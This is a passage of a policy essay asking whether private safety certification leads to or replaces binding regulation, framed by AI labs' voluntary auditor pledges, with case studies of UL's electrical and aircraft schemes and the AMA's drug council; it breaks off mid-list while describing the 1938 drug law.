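# Does private safety certification lead to AI regulation or replace it?

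## Private certification and the ways it can relate to law

In private safety certification, a body outside government checks a product or a company against a written standard and states whether it passes. Household appliances, food factories and medical devices go through it. In December 2026, six AI companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) are trying something similar. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that they have promised the White House to hire outside auditors of model safety by the end of the month, though the pledges are voluntary. No federal statute requires such audits, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which has passed. Other industries have long faced the question of whether such arrangements lead to binding rules or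 replace them.

### From standard to certificate

The hair dryer is a simple first example. It has a live, uninsulated heating coil, and people use it next to a full sink. From 1980 through 1986, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal regulator of household goods, received reports of 110 electrocutions from dryers that had touched water, an average of 15.7 a year, according to its *Substantial Product Hazard List* (2011).

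Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a private American body that writes safety standards and tests products, responded through UL 859, its voluntary standard for household grooming appliances. From October 1987, the standard required a hair dryer to protect its user if it fell into water while switched off. From January 1991, the protection also had to work while the dryer was switched on. Makers met the requirement with a block-shaped plug containing a circuit interrupter, which cuts the power in a fraction of a second.

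Someone has to examine a dryer to establish that it meets a standard. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US government's standards agency NIST, distinguishes gathering evidence from stating that the requirements are met. A laboratory test produces evidence about a product, and an audit produces evidence about an organisation by comparing its records and practices with a list of requirements. Someone then issues a statement that the requirements are met, which is called a declaration if it comes from the maker and a certificate if it comes from a body independent of both maker and user. The certifier need not have written the standard. When the CPSC looked, UL's directory listed 16 suppliers as complying with UL 859, and the directory of Intertek, a competing certifier, listed another 42.

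Two further steps are meant to keep certificates reliable. Surveillance means checking again after the certificate is issued, for instance by buying dryers in shops and retesting them. Accreditation means that a higher body approves the certifier. For products used in workplaces, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) does this itself. It recognises private laboratories that comply with two international standards for testing and certifying bodies, and then audits them. Carnahan and Phelps note that accreditation bodies vouch for their own compliance with the standard that governs them, with peer review among accreditors as an additional check.

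The later steps in certification, such as testing, cannot make up for a bad standard. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot. If the standard covers the cord but ignores the heating element, even a good laboratory cannot show that the pot is electrically safe by testing to that standard.

Every step of certification can involve payment. A standards body may get its income from membership dues, sales of its documents or testing fees. Independent testing is commonly a service to the manufacturer, according to the National Academies. The manufacturer may want reassurance, or a customer or regulator may require the test. In each case, the manufacturer usually pays and often picks the laboratory. This is the client-pays arrangement, but a buyer, an insurer, an industry-wide levy or the taxpayer could fund the same test instead. Certifiers may also pay fees to the body that accredits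 them, or the state may cover the cost.

The UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation interviewed experts from cybersecurity, aerospace, nuclear safety, medical devices and other fields for *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023). The Centre reported that certification was consistently among the last governance tools to mature, after principles, standards and assessment methods. Until a standard exists, an auditor has little to check a company against except the company's own promises.

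### How a private standard acquires legal force

A private certification scheme may have no link to the law. A company can still want the certificate because shoppers trust the mark or because rivals have it. Even a scheme with a government's name on it can work this way. The Environmental Protection Agency's Energy Star label is voluntary, and private certifiers check the products.

Contracts add some pressure to certify. A retailer can refuse to stock uncertified dryers, a public agency can refuse to buy them, and an insurer can charge more to cover a building that contains them. This gives the maker a strong commercial reason to comply, but the obligation applies only where a contract imposes it, and a maker that can sell elsewhere may ignore it.

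Regulators can also use a private standard in enforcement before they make it a federal rule. In November 2002 the CPSC's head of compliance wrote to makers and importers that staff would treat any consumer hair dryer without the immersion protection in UL 859 as a substantial hazard, although the standard was still formally voluntary. Between 1991 and the drafting of the federal rule, there were 30 recalls of dryers that lacked this protection.

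The rule came in 2011 and is a clear example of incorporation by reference, in which a law makes a private standard binding by naming it. It named section 5 of UL 859 in the 10th edition, approved in August 2002 and revised through June 2010, along with the matching section of UL's standard for salon dryers. Customs must now refuse dryers that lack the protection, as CPSC's *Hand Supported Hair Dryers* explains. One commenter asked whether the rule would also require makers to test and certify their dryers, and the answer was no. A law can therefore make a private standard binding while leaving certification voluntary, as this rule did.

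A safe harbour works through the courts instead. The standard remains optional, but a certified company gets protection if someone sues. In a weak version, the court presumes that the company took proper care, and the injured person can still prove otherwise. In the strongest version, the court must dismiss the case if the company holds the certificate. The stronger the protection, the more the certifier's accuracy matters, because a wrong certificate can also leave the victim without a remedy.

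Finally, a government can make the rules itself and license private bodies to do the inspections. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) does this with radio transmitters. It approves the private bodies that certify the devices, tells them how to choose samples for surveillance, and requires an annual report on what they found. Two of the three AI bills that Hashim and colleagues describe would rely on private verifiers in a similar way, while the third would put government evaluators inside the companies.

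### Three outcomes, and capture

A private scheme may make binding rules easier to adopt. By the time legislators or regulators take an interest, engineers have settled the technical details, laboratories know how to run the test and most of the industry already complies, so a law costs little and meets little resistance. Hair dryers are close to a pure example. The 2011 rule rests on a 2008 statute that lets the CPSC put a product on its hazard list only if a voluntary standard already deals with the defect, has reduced injuries and has substantial compliance. Without UL 859, the CPSC could not have used that power. All six comments on its proposal were broadly in favour.

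The scheme may instead substitute for binding rules. Officials decide that it is good enough and drop, delay or weaken a rule they would otherwise have made. This report uses "forestalling" for voluntary action by companies that aims at this result or produces it. (Lawyers use "preemption" to mean a federal law overriding state laws.) Substitution is not always bad for the public. If a scheme covers nearly everyone and prevents nearly all the deaths, a law would add little. Substitution is harmful when the scheme is weak but its existence still persuades people that the problem has been dealt with.

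In the remaining outcome, the state enacts the private standard but does not update it as knowledge advances. This can happen because the law names a dated edition. UL can revise UL 859 when its own procedures allow, but the federal rule requires the edition it names until the CPSC amends it. A few years' lag hardly matters for a plug that cuts the power, but it matters a great deal where scientists are still finding out what the danger is. Amendments are not quick, either. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 workshop where presenters said that a new OSHA standard passes through seven stages and can take 10 to 12 years.

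These outcomes can occur one after another in the same industry. A certification scheme may delay legislation for two decades, after which lawmakers use its standards as the text of the law.

Capture is the process of steering a regulator, standard-setter or auditor towards the interests of those it is meant to check. It can accompany any of the three outcomes. Companies may write a lenient standard that later becomes law, get a certifier to relax its checks while its seal is keeping legislators from acting, or lobby against updating an old limit that suits them. All three outcomes can also happen without capture; a slow enough procedure, for example, will freeze a standard. Evidence of capture therefore does not show which outcome an industry is heading for, and a standard that became law was not necessarily a good one.

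### What to ask of each case

Five questions make very different industries comparable. The last column answers them for hair dryers.

| Question | Why it matters | Hair dryers |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid for the checking? | A certifier that needs the client's next contract has a reason to be lenient | Manufacturers, as clients of UL or Intertek |
| Who bore the loss from a wrong certificate? | If strangers bear it, maker and certifier may barely notice the error | The person holding the dryer; the maker also risked a recall |
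| How much of the industry did the scheme cover? | Firms outside it can undercut those inside | Over 95% of dryers on sale |
| What triggered the law? | A disaster, a scandal and a routine procedure produce different laws | A new statutory power, used when deaths were already near zero |
| What became of the private standard afterwards? | It may go on developing, freeze or disappear | The federal rule named one dated edition |

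The CPSC based its coverage figure on the three largest suppliers, all listed as compliant, which had about 92% of sales, and added an allowance for the smaller listed firms. About 23 million dryers were sold a year, so even at 95% coverage more than a million unprotected dryers could have reached bathrooms annually. That is a small gap for a law to close when the product kills one user at a time, but the same coverage would be far less reassuring where a single uncovered firm could do enormous damage.

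### What history cannot settle

The well-known cases of private certification are a biased sample. Industries leave extensive records when they have a disaster such as an explosion or produce a famous institution. Historians rarely study modest private schemes that worked or that closed without much notice.

Writers who look to history for lessons on AI often choose their cases in ways that limit what they can conclude. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 student note in the Washington University Law Review, draws on the American steamboat acts of 1838, 1852 and 1871, the food and drug laws of 1906, and the Red Flag Acts. It classifies them all as laws that failed to prevent harm or unintentionally caused it. These cases can show how regulation goes wrong, but not how often. They also give little support to the note's claim that frameworks succeed only when they bring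 in technical expertise, central oversight and a way to adapt, because testing that claim requires successes as well. Narayanan and colleagues have the reverse problem. Their workshop set out to study fields with well-established standards, which excluded fields where standards never took hold. It covered banking, workplace safety, cybersecurity, green building and medical devices.

The other difficulty is that nobody can observe what law would have come without the private scheme. Reported electrocutions from wet hair dryers fell to 9.75 a year in 1987–1990, to 1.71 in 1991–1997 and to 0.3 in 1998–2007. The drops follow the two revisions of UL 859 closely enough that the standard very probably caused much of the decline. Its effect on the law is less clear. The federal rule came twenty-four years after the first private requirement. UL 859 may have made that rule possible, or the federal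 government might have acted in 1990 if people had kept dying at the rate of 15 a year. The record is consistent with both explanations. Comparing similar industries helps a little, and so does examining timing, for example when companies announce a scheme just as a bill starts to advance. Experiments can assign auditors or pledges at random, but they can answer only narrow questions.

A more systematic way to compare is to choose the cases by rule and score each of them on the same scale. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, a study led from Oxford, did this for nine auditing regimes, eight of them American. They began with sectors that governments class as critical infrastructure, kept those with fast innovation as measured by patents, and took a typical product or system from each. The nine were:

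- airworthiness of civil aircraft
- radio-frequency devices
- cybersecurity at nuclear plants, at government contractors and in the bulk power grid
- large online platforms (the European case)
- company annual reports
- risk monitoring of financial securities
- medical software

The researchers scored every regime on what they call criticality, meaning how severe the harm to outsiders could be, how uncertain the risks are, how costly it is to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. The scores rest on proxies. For uncertainty, they used the length of the relevant international standards and the share of them still in development, and for sensitivity, they used official secrecy classifications. They also measured how concentrated each market is. Then they recorded who develops the audit, who collects the evidence, who judges it and who checks the auditors, and ranked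 the regimes.

Public bodies did more of the auditing where criticality and concentration were high. In aviation, they are heavily involved in developing audits, collecting evidence and judging it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges only the auditors. From this pattern, Stein and colleagues derive a procedure for choosing auditors in new fields. The first step is to ask how critical the audit is, because high criticality calls for an auditor whom the company neither picks nor pays. The second is to ask who has, or could efficiently build, the necessary staff, skills and access, because a large volume of routine audits will overwhelm a public agency.

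Applying the procedure to advanced AI suggests that public bodies should take a direct part in safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Private firms under public oversight could audit a company's governance and security, and run tests that examine only a model's inputs and outputs. The public bodies might need hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction the size of the US.

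Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they measured neither the effectiveness of the nine regimes nor any causal relationships. Following earlier work on hybrid forms of governance, they assume that a regime is effective when its auditors fit its conditions. They rely on that assumption to get from how industries assign audits to how AI audits should be assigned, and nine ranked cases cannot test it.

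They looked at audits that regulation already required, so their sample could not include a private scheme that had prevented regulation. When they describe change over time, it is often from public to private auditing. In aviation, the life sciences and several other fields, public bodies first learned the work through continued access to information, then wrote more standardised guidelines, and later let private auditors take over some of the audits.

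## How Underwriters Laboratories fared with electrical goods and with aircraft

UL, the laboratory behind the hair-dryer standard, has certified electrical goods since the 1890s, and city inspectors came to rely on its mark. In the early 1920s it also tried to certify American aircraft and pilots, but its aircraft registry closed after four years and federal licences replaced it. Insurers backed both schemes, which makes them fairer to compare than most.

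### The electrical mark

UL began as a service to fire insurers. The Chicago Board of Fire Underwriters hired an electrical investigator, William Merrill, to help officials at the 1893 exposition, which had a Palace of Electricity (Cheit 1990, *Setting Safety Standards*). In 1894 Merrill founded a bureau to tell insurance companies which electrical equipment was a fire risk. It soon became affiliated with the insurers' national board.

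The bureau started out serving insurers, but its funding began to shift in 1901, when it incorporated as Underwriters Laboratories (UL) and offered its tests directly to manufacturers. A manufacturer paid for the test and, if the product passed, paid again to display the label. UL remained legally tied to the insurance industry until 1936, when it became an independent nonprofit corporation. In 1943 a federal court agreed with the tax authorities that testing for public safety was a business, though Congress later restored the tax exemption.

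UL made its listing depend on surveillance, which it calls a follow-up service. Its inspectors visit each factory about four times a year, unannounced, and may also check goods from the open market. Cheit found that UL kept up this rate regardless of a client's record, and that this went far beyond any public enforcement scheme. UL had an incentive to be thorough because the visits earned fees and a labelled product that failed could lead to a lawsuit. In 1984 manufacturers at 35,381 sites in 64 countries used more than 2.5 billion UL labels.

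The UL label acquired legal force mainly through building law. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private membership body founded in 1896, publishes the National Electrical Code, which sets rules for wiring buildings. NFPA's members include manufacturers, insurers, firefighters and officials, and volunteer committees draft its codes. The drafters expect governments to adopt the codes, which refer throughout to "the authority having jurisdiction", meaning whichever official will enforce them. Cities and states enact the National Electrical Code, and local inspectors apply it. By 1990 it had the force of law in virtually every state.

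The National Electrical Code governs installation, but other codes cover the products themselves. Municipal building codes often incorporate UL standards, and many require certification by a "nationally recognized testing laboratory", sometimes naming UL as an example. Local law therefore often requires certification as well as compliance with the standard, whereas the federal hair-dryer rule did not require certification.

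When a private code determines what builders may buy, companies have an incentive to manipulate it. In the 1980s a maker of steel conduit, the metal pipe that protects wiring, packed an NFPA annual meeting with its supporters to keep plastic conduit out of the National Electrical Code. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the company in 1988. NFPA gave its Standards Council more authority so that a crowd at the annual meeting could no longer write code text.

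OSHA's recognition programme authorises each private laboratory to certify particular kinds of workplace equipment, so a factory owner can rely on several marks besides UL's. *Lenny and Goliath*, an article in the product-compliance trade publication *In Compliance*, reports that after more than ten laboratories had gained this status, UL still had at least 80% of the listings for electrical appliances and equipment and well over 90% of the market for components. But manufacturers could compare quotes, and costs and waiting times had fallen.

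But competition has drawbacks. Rival laboratories generally test to UL's standards without paying to write them. Cheit reports that government studies found some laboratories far less demanding than others when they tested woodstoves to the same UL standard. A manufacturer with a choice of certifiers can look for a lenient one as well as a cheap one, so the accrediting agency has to detect lenient testing.

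### Forty-seven pilots

After the First World War, aircraft insurers faced a problem like Merrill's. No federal agency regulated civil flying, and an insurer pricing a policy had little information except a "pilot's statement", in which pilots exaggerated their hours and left out their accidents. According to UL's *Safety Takes Flight*, a company history, the National Aircraft Underwriters Association resolved in July 1920 to have UL inspect planes and set manufacturing standards. From July 1921, its members agreed to insure an aircraft against fire, theft, collision, stranding or sinking only if UL had registered it.

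UL also registered pilots, reasoning that a good plane would not protect against a bad pilot. Applicants gave their full flying history, including accidents, passed a medical examination and named two referees from the aviation industry. Major R. W. "Shorty" Schroeder, a former chief test pilot at the military's McCook Field, wrote to each referee. A pilot's registration lasted twelve months, and UL suspended it after any crash. A plane's registration cost $5 and lasted for the life of the plane, which carried a five-letter mark. In August 1921 UL also published *Rules of the Air*, the first set of rules for civilian aircraft in the United States.

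Registration recorded a plane's owner, maker and specifications but didn't establish that the plane was fit to fly, so UL added an airworthiness certificate in 1922. An engineer inspected the plane, filled in a 17-page report and watched the test flight from the ground to stay safe. Schroeder recruited 33 inspectors across the country to do this work.

UL registered few pilots and planes. Between 1921 and 1925 it registered 47 pilots and 44 planes, and certified 11 planes as airworthy, or one for every three inspectors. A 1921 estimate put the country's civil pilots at 1,200, so even if all 47 had been registered at the same time, UL would have covered only about 4% of them. UL's history is likely to present the episode favorably, which makes these low figures more believable.

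Many people wrote to UL expressing interest in the scheme, but few brought in a plane. The insurers' agreement bound only owners who wanted a policy from a member of the association, and even they did not need the airworthiness certificate. Pilots who flew uninsured could ignore UL altogether, and they probably included many of those whom a safety scheme most needed to reach.

### The industry asks for a law

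According to UL, it was becoming clear by 1923 that the federal government would have to take over. Aviation needed airports, marked routes, and nationally enforceable traffic rules. Schroeder left in April 1925 for a job at an aircraft company, and UL's department closed the same year.

The Air Commerce Act followed in May 1926. According to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2012), President Coolidge signed it at the urging of industry leaders, who believed that aviation could not reach its commercial potential without federal action. *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, the FAA's biographical sketch of the first federal aviation regulator, adds that many people feared chaos as unregulated aircraft and uncertified pilots filled the skies. MacCracken, a Chicago lawyer and wartime flying instructor, helped write the Act and then ran the new Aeronautics Branch in the Department of Commerce,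 the FAA's predecessor.

MacCracken issued the first regulations on the last day of 1926. Every aircraft in interstate or foreign commerce needed a licence and an identification number, and its pilot needed a private or commercial licence. Mechanics who repaired these aircraft also needed licences. Anyone who failed to apply by the deadline, which was eventually set at May 1, 1927, faced a $500 fine. The Branch also appointed an initial 57 doctors to examine pilots.

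Much of this resembles the UL scheme, which had also used painted marks, medical examinations, airworthiness inspections and a distinction between private and commercial flying. But the resemblance is weak evidence of borrowing. UL claims only to have done these things first, and the FAA traces the federal rules to MacCracken and to commercial pressure. Any regulator starting from nothing would probably want to identify the plane and examine the pilot. MacCracken may well have known of the registry, since UL ran it from Chicago, but that doesn't show that he used it.

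The aircraft case does not fit the idea that private schemes prevent regulation. UL's registry was too small to persuade anyone that the problem was solved, and the companies that would be regulated wanted the law. The registry may have given federal inspectors a model, but there is no evidence that they needed one.

### Can the mark do without the state?

Mises Daily's *What Keeps Us Safe?* (1996), published by a free-market institute that promotes Austrian economics, draws a different lesson from UL, presenting it as proof that the market can regulate itself. The article argues that UL is private and thrives on its reputation, without any law requiring its use. It counts the certification of pilots and planes among UL's achievements but doesn't mention how few UL certified. Advocates of insurance for AI developers also appeal to UL's history.

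Part of the argument is right. UL was certifying electrical equipment more than seventy years before Congress created the CPSC in 1972. In the 1980s UL had over 500 published safety standards, while the CPSC had adopted about a dozen since 1973 and lost several of them in court. Private buyers also enforce private standards. Cheit notes that the retailer J. C. Penney wrote them into its purchase orders, and that gas utilities generally refused to install or service an appliance without a certificate from the gas industry's laboratory. Some insurers charged manufacturers more for product liability cover if they used a laboratory other than UL.

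The claim about compulsion is wrong, though, for any product that a building code requires to be listed. The article describes it as a compliment to UL that many state regulations copy its requirements, but those regulations also make the requirements compulsory.

With little legal support, the UL mark's reputation did not get most woodstoves certified. UL had been certifying them for more than 25 years when it formally proposed a standard in 1978. In the mid-1970s, only scattered local rules required certified stoves, and independent laboratories had certified no more than 10 to 25% of them. The share rose dramatically after the CPSC proposed a federal labelling rule. By contrast, practically every television set and microwave oven had a UL listing. Law was not the only difference, since television makers also had to satisfy large retailers. The aircraft registry also missed nearly all pilots,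 even with the insurers' agreement behind it.

### Public and private standards for the same hazards

A separate question is whether private standards are also weaker than public ones. Cheit looked for hazards on which both a private body and a federal agency had written standards, found four usable pairs, and conducted 72 interviews in 1984 and 1985 with people involved. There were no reliable figures for costs and benefits, so Cheit used a loose test, counting a standard as reasonable if credible evidence suggested that its benefits were more than trivial and that its costs did not greatly exceed them.

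| Hazard | Private standard | Federal standard |
|---|---|---|
| Woodstoves | UL: reasonable | CPSC: too strict |
| Gas space heaters | Gas industry laboratory's committee: reasonable | CPSC: reasonable |
| Explosions in grain elevators | NFPA: too lax | OSHA: reasonable |
| Fires aboard aircraft | NFPA: too strict | FAA: too strict |

In all four cases, the federal agencies tended to underestimate costs and overestimate benefits. The private bodies were much less predictable. NFPA produced both the laxest standard in the set and one that went further than the FAA's. The latter required extra fire extinguishers and training whose benefits Cheit considered minuscule.

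The lax standard covered grain dust, which burns explosively when it hangs in the air. Explosions in American grain-handling facilities killed 146 people between 1976 and 1987. NFPA wrote its standard to control sparks and other ignition sources but did almost nothing about the dust, because the grain trade objected to cleanup rules. NFPA's own liaison to the committee could not name one firm that used the standard. OSHA did regulate the dust, after almost ten years of work.

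UL was in a stronger position than an NFPA committee. Its engineers write the standards themselves, and a manufacturer that needs the label usually has to accept their decisions. But UL cannot demand too much, because it would lose credibility if manufacturers openly challenged its standards. Cheit found that the engineers did a good deal of educated guessing, often erring on the side of safety. To test a stove's glass door, for example, UL swung a two-inch steel ball at it from an angle that an engineer said "seemed about right".

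The fees also influenced UL's standards, mostly in what they left out. About 60% of woodstove fires come from creosote, a flammable tar that builds up in the chimney, but UL's standard did not test how much of it a stove produced. UL maintained that no suitable test existed, though another laboratory was already measuring creosote for clients. One of UL's engineers told Cheit that UL would develop a test if the industry asked for one and paid for it. Liability law also discouraged UL from testing for creosote, since doing so would have meant accepting that creosote was the product's fault rather than the user's.

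Cheit found that private bodies tend to write a standard early and revise it as they go, while government agencies usually step in late, often after a disaster, and write a rule once. But private revision can also stall. UL was reluctant to tighten its standard for metal chimneys because lawyers could then cite the change as evidence that the hundreds of thousands of chimneys already in use were unsafe.

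Forestalling regulation was a dominant motive in only one of the four cases. While the CPSC considered regulating gas space heaters, the private committee strengthened its standard in several ways, but it refused to require an oxygen depletion sensor, which protects against carbon monoxide poisoning, until the CPSC had done so. For woodstoves, UL changed its warning labels to placate the CPSC, but most of its standard had nothing to do with the threat of regulation.

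These verdicts come from a favourable sample, because Cheit deliberately chose private bodies with good reputations and excluded trade associations, which write many standards and have the most obvious conflict of interest. Hazards with both a private and a public standard are also rare. The four pairs refute the idea that private standards are always weaker than public ones, but they cannot show how often typical private standards are weaker.

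### The aluminium-wire connectors

In 1995 UL and the CPSC disagreed openly about a connector, costing about $2, for aluminium wiring. Builders had put this wiring in as many as two million American homes between 1965 and 1973, and its connections could overheat and start fires. The CPSC had sued 26 manufacturers over the wiring. The CPSC advised owners either to rewire in copper or to have an electrician fit a crimped connector, which was expensive and needed a tool that consumers could not buy.

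In February 1995 Ideal Industries introduced a twist-on connector, a plastic cap filled with anti-corrosion paste, to join aluminium wire to copper. UL listed it, the first such listing since 1987 according to a meeting record reproduced by InspectAPedia, a building-inspection website. Staff at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) objected to the connector's use in existing homes. On May 1 they sent their concerns to UL's chief engineer in a letter that InspectAPedia's *Aluminum wiring repair* also reproduces.

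The argument was mainly about the standard, UL 486C, rather than whether the connector had passed its tests. King (1995), of the CPSC staff, recorded a September meeting on the subject in *Twist-On Wire Connectors for Aluminum Wire*. There, the consulting engineer Jesse Aronstein said that UL tested with high currents in a laboratory, while electrical boxes in homes carry lower currents but can reach 100% humidity and undergo temperature changes of 80 degrees Celsius. He reported that the new connector had not kept a stable, low-resistance contact in initial testing. Similar connectors had failed in less than a year at currents no higher than the circuit's rating.

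In reply to the CPSC, UL argued that its high-current heating test already separated good connections from bad ones and that the paste kept out moisture. It said that wire taken from old houses varied too much to give repeatable results. UL had done no long-term study of the connector, and it said that requiring one for every new product would delay innovations for years. It also suggested that past studies "manipulated to show a certain performance" had swayed the CPSC's staff. UL still offered to take part in more tests if they included the crimped connector the CPSC recommended.

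UL reasonably argued that consumers were already joining aluminium wires with connectors meant only for copper, because the recommended repair was expensive and hard to get. The Mises article made the same case more bluntly, saying that opposition to the new cap would leave the old hazard in place. But UL was also in an awkward position, because it had written the standard, tested the product against it and had the manufacturer as a client, and was now defending all of this to a federal agency. Ideal told the September meeting that it relied on UL and the National Electrical Code for its safety requirements.

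The meeting settled little. Ideal conceded that it did not intend the connector for refitting a whole house, though its early marketing may have suggested otherwise. CPSC staff declined to change their advice and hoped for more test data. Homeowners were left with contradictory signals from UL and the CPSC. In *New Connector Unsafe?*, an exchange in a building magazine's letters column, Hanlon recommended the connector as a cheaper, UL-approved option, and Friedman replied that the CPSC did not recommend it. The wiring's safety was still in dispute fifteen years later. Trotta (2010), in *Aluminum Wiring Repair Recommendations*, records that Peter Pollak, who had represented the aluminium industry's association at a 1995 meeting, asked CPSC staff to reconsider whether the wiring was hazardous at all.

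### Why only the electrical mark lasted

Electrical goods are used in buildings, where local governments already had codes and inspectors. An inspector cannot test a cable or a heater on site but can easily look for a UL label. Cities could therefore rely on UL's testing without funding a laboratory, and UL gained customers who needed its label. No such arrangement existed for aircraft, which could leave a city's jurisdiction within minutes. The only organisations asking for UL's mark on them were insurers with few policies to sell.

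Volume also mattered, because UL could spread the cost of an electrical standard over a vast number of labels, while 44 aircraft registrations at $5 each brought in $220 over four years. UL still reasoned this way in the 1980s, when it turned down requests for special standards for aircraft fire extinguishers because the market was too small to cover the cost of the work.

Electrical goods and aircraft also pose different kinds of danger. A well-made lamp is safe whatever the neighbours plug in, so certification is useful even if some manufacturers stay out. But a careful pilot can still collide with one who has never read *Rules of the Air*, so traffic rules have to bind every pilot. UL could only suspend the registration of people who had volunteered for it.

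Finally, airlines and mail carriers needed a national system of lit routes, which certification could not supply. The Aeronautics Branch switched on its first light beacon in December 1926, near Moline, Illinois, and by January 1929 it had lit the whole transcontinental airway. Aviation companies accepted licences and fines as part of a law that also gave them these routes. Electrical manufacturers had much less to gain from a federal takeover, since the wiring was private and local law already recognised the mark they were paying for.

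## The American Medical Association's drug seal and federal drug law

In 1905 American doctors set up a scheme to judge medicines. Like UL's aircraft registry, it was voluntary, but it was much larger and lasted fifty years. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, says in *The History of Drug Regulation* that the scheme controlled a substantial part of the drug market.

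### What the Council asked of a drug

Around 1900, manufacturers sold many medicines with secret ingredients and extravagant claims. The American Medical Association (AMA), the doctors' professional body, began exposing them in its journal. Wardell and Lasagna record in *Regulation and Drug Development* that in 1903 a joint committee of doctors and pharmacists proposed a private bureau to certify the identity, purity, quality and strength of medicines, at the manufacturers' expense. The committee thought the federal government should do this, but all efforts to secure federal control had failed. The AMA's House of Delegates rejected the proposal in 1904.

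The following year the AMA created its Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry. Simmons (1905), the editor of the AMA's journal, explained in *Letter from Chicago* that the Council was technically a committee to advise the journal on which products to advertise. But it would also judge products that nobody had offered for advertisement and list the ones it approved in a book, *New and Nonofficial Remedies*. The Council's fifteen members included Harvey Wiley and Lyman Kebler of the federal Bureau of Chemistry, which soon had the job of enforcing the first national food and drug law, passed in 1906.

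By 1919 the Council had ten rules, which its secretary, Puckner (1919), set out in *The Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry, Present and Future*. A manufacturer had to disclose the quantities of a drug's ingredients for publication and supply methods for checking them. The label had to state the amount of any poisonous ingredient. The drug's name could not mislead or hint at the disease it treated, and the manufacturer could not exaggerate its benefits or, in most cases, advertise it to the public. The drug also had to show promise of being useful. The Council rejected mixtures unless the manufacturer could justify combining the ingredients, and it did not accept a mass of testimonials from doctors as justification.

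The rules on composition mattered because a published formula could be accurate but misleading. The promoters of Venarsen, an arsenic preparation that doctors injected, described it as a comparatively non-toxic organic compound and gave its arsenic content. Some doctors assumed that it resembled salvarsan, an established arsenic drug, but it contained sodium cacodylate, a form of arsenic that Puckner called notoriously inactive. The AMA had a chemical laboratory for analysing drugs, and the Department of Agriculture also analysed dubious ones for it.

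If the Council objected to a drug, it told the manufacturer, who could change the label, the name or the claims. If the manufacturer refused, or the drug was worthless, the Council prepared a critical report for the AMA's journal. Acceptance usually lasted three years, after which the Council re-examined the drug using current knowledge, which helped keep its standards from becoming outdated.

### Refusing advertisements

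The Council could not stop anyone from selling a drug, but the AMA could refuse to advertise it in its journals. To qualify, a drug had to meet the standards of what became the Seal of Acceptance, which covered its identity, toxicity and efficacy and the truthfulness of the claims made about it. The list also influenced doctors directly. Puckner suggested that doctors ask any salesman pressing them to prescribe an unlisted drug why it was not in the book.

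The AMA tried to extend the boycott by asking other medical journals to refuse advertisements for remedies the Council had not accepted. *Advertising Unofficial Preparations* (1908) replied that the independent medical press could not and should not comply. *Look for the Union Label* (1907) pointed out that the Council had originally promised that a product's absence from the list would not count against it. But California's medical journal was now telling readers to be suspicious of any unlisted product. The criticism was fair, since Puckner himself accepted that some drugs of real therapeutic value remained off the list because their manufacturers objected to one of the rules.

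The Council also struggled to get its findings to doctors. *The Abolition of Secret Remedies* (1905) complained that more than three months after the Council published its report on compounds of acetanilid, a painkiller that depresses the heart, few medical journals had mentioned it. In 1919 Puckner estimated that for every dollar spent promoting rational medicine, thousands went to promoting harmful preparations. A manufacturer could keep repeating its advertisement indefinitely after the Council published its single critical report.

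Still, for three decades the Council dealt with claims that the law barely restricted. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the 1906 law did not cover false claims about what a drug could cure. Congress banned such claims the next year, but only if they were fraudulent as well as false. In 1922 the government lost a case over a liniment advertised as a cure for tuberculosis, because a manufacturer who believed in the product had no intent to defraud. Wardell and Lasagna call the Council strikingly successful by comparison. Leading companies gradually and grudgingly conformed, and by 1946, the AMA's trustees reported, submissions were swamping the Council's office.

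### Elixir Sulfanilamide

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug that patients with streptococcal infections had used safely as a tablet and powder. Its chief chemist had found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a deadly poison. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), an FDA account, the company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity, then sent out 633 shipments. The law did not require toxicity tests. A few simple animal experiments, or a look at the medical journals, would have revealed the danger.

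Geiling noted in a study of the poisonings that the company had not submitted the elixir to the Council. The FDA did not know what was in it either. On October 11, about a month after the first shipments, the AMA received reports of deaths from doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma. It obtained samples, and its laboratory identified diethylene glycol as the poison. According to Geiling, the laboratory found roughly 10% sulfanilamide in about 72% diethylene glycol. The AMA immediately warned the public through newspapers and radio. The FDA learned of the deaths on October 14, from a doctor in New York.

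The FDA assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to recovering the elixir. They searched thousands of sales slips and found one bottle on a patient's grave. The FDA could seize the product only for misbranding, because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. If the company had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no power to seize it.

All but about six of the 240 gallons that the company had distributed came back. Those six gallons killed more than 100 people, many of them children. Geiling counted at least 76 deaths, but later figures are higher. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* gives 105, and the FDA's *Time Line* gives 107.

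The AMA therefore had the expertise to identify the poison but could not make Massengill submit the product before selling it. The Council did examine heavily promoted drugs without being asked, but that was little help with a product that had been on sale for only a few weeks.

### Safety before sale

A bill to replace the 1906 law had been before Congress since 1933, but it did not require drugs to be approved before sale. Cavers, who helped draft the bill, concedes in his history, *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, that the disaster might well have happened even if the bill had already passed. The FDA would have had better grounds for seizing the elixir, but only once it was on the market. Cavers thought a broad licensing system would have been politically impossible, and doubted that anyone could yet solve its scientific and administrative problems.

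After the deaths, Congress added a section on new drugs, and President Roosevelt signed the Act in June 1938. Before selling a new drug across state lines, a manufacturer now had to send the Secretary of Agriculture, whose department included the FDA:

- full reports of safety tests
- the drug's ingredients and composition
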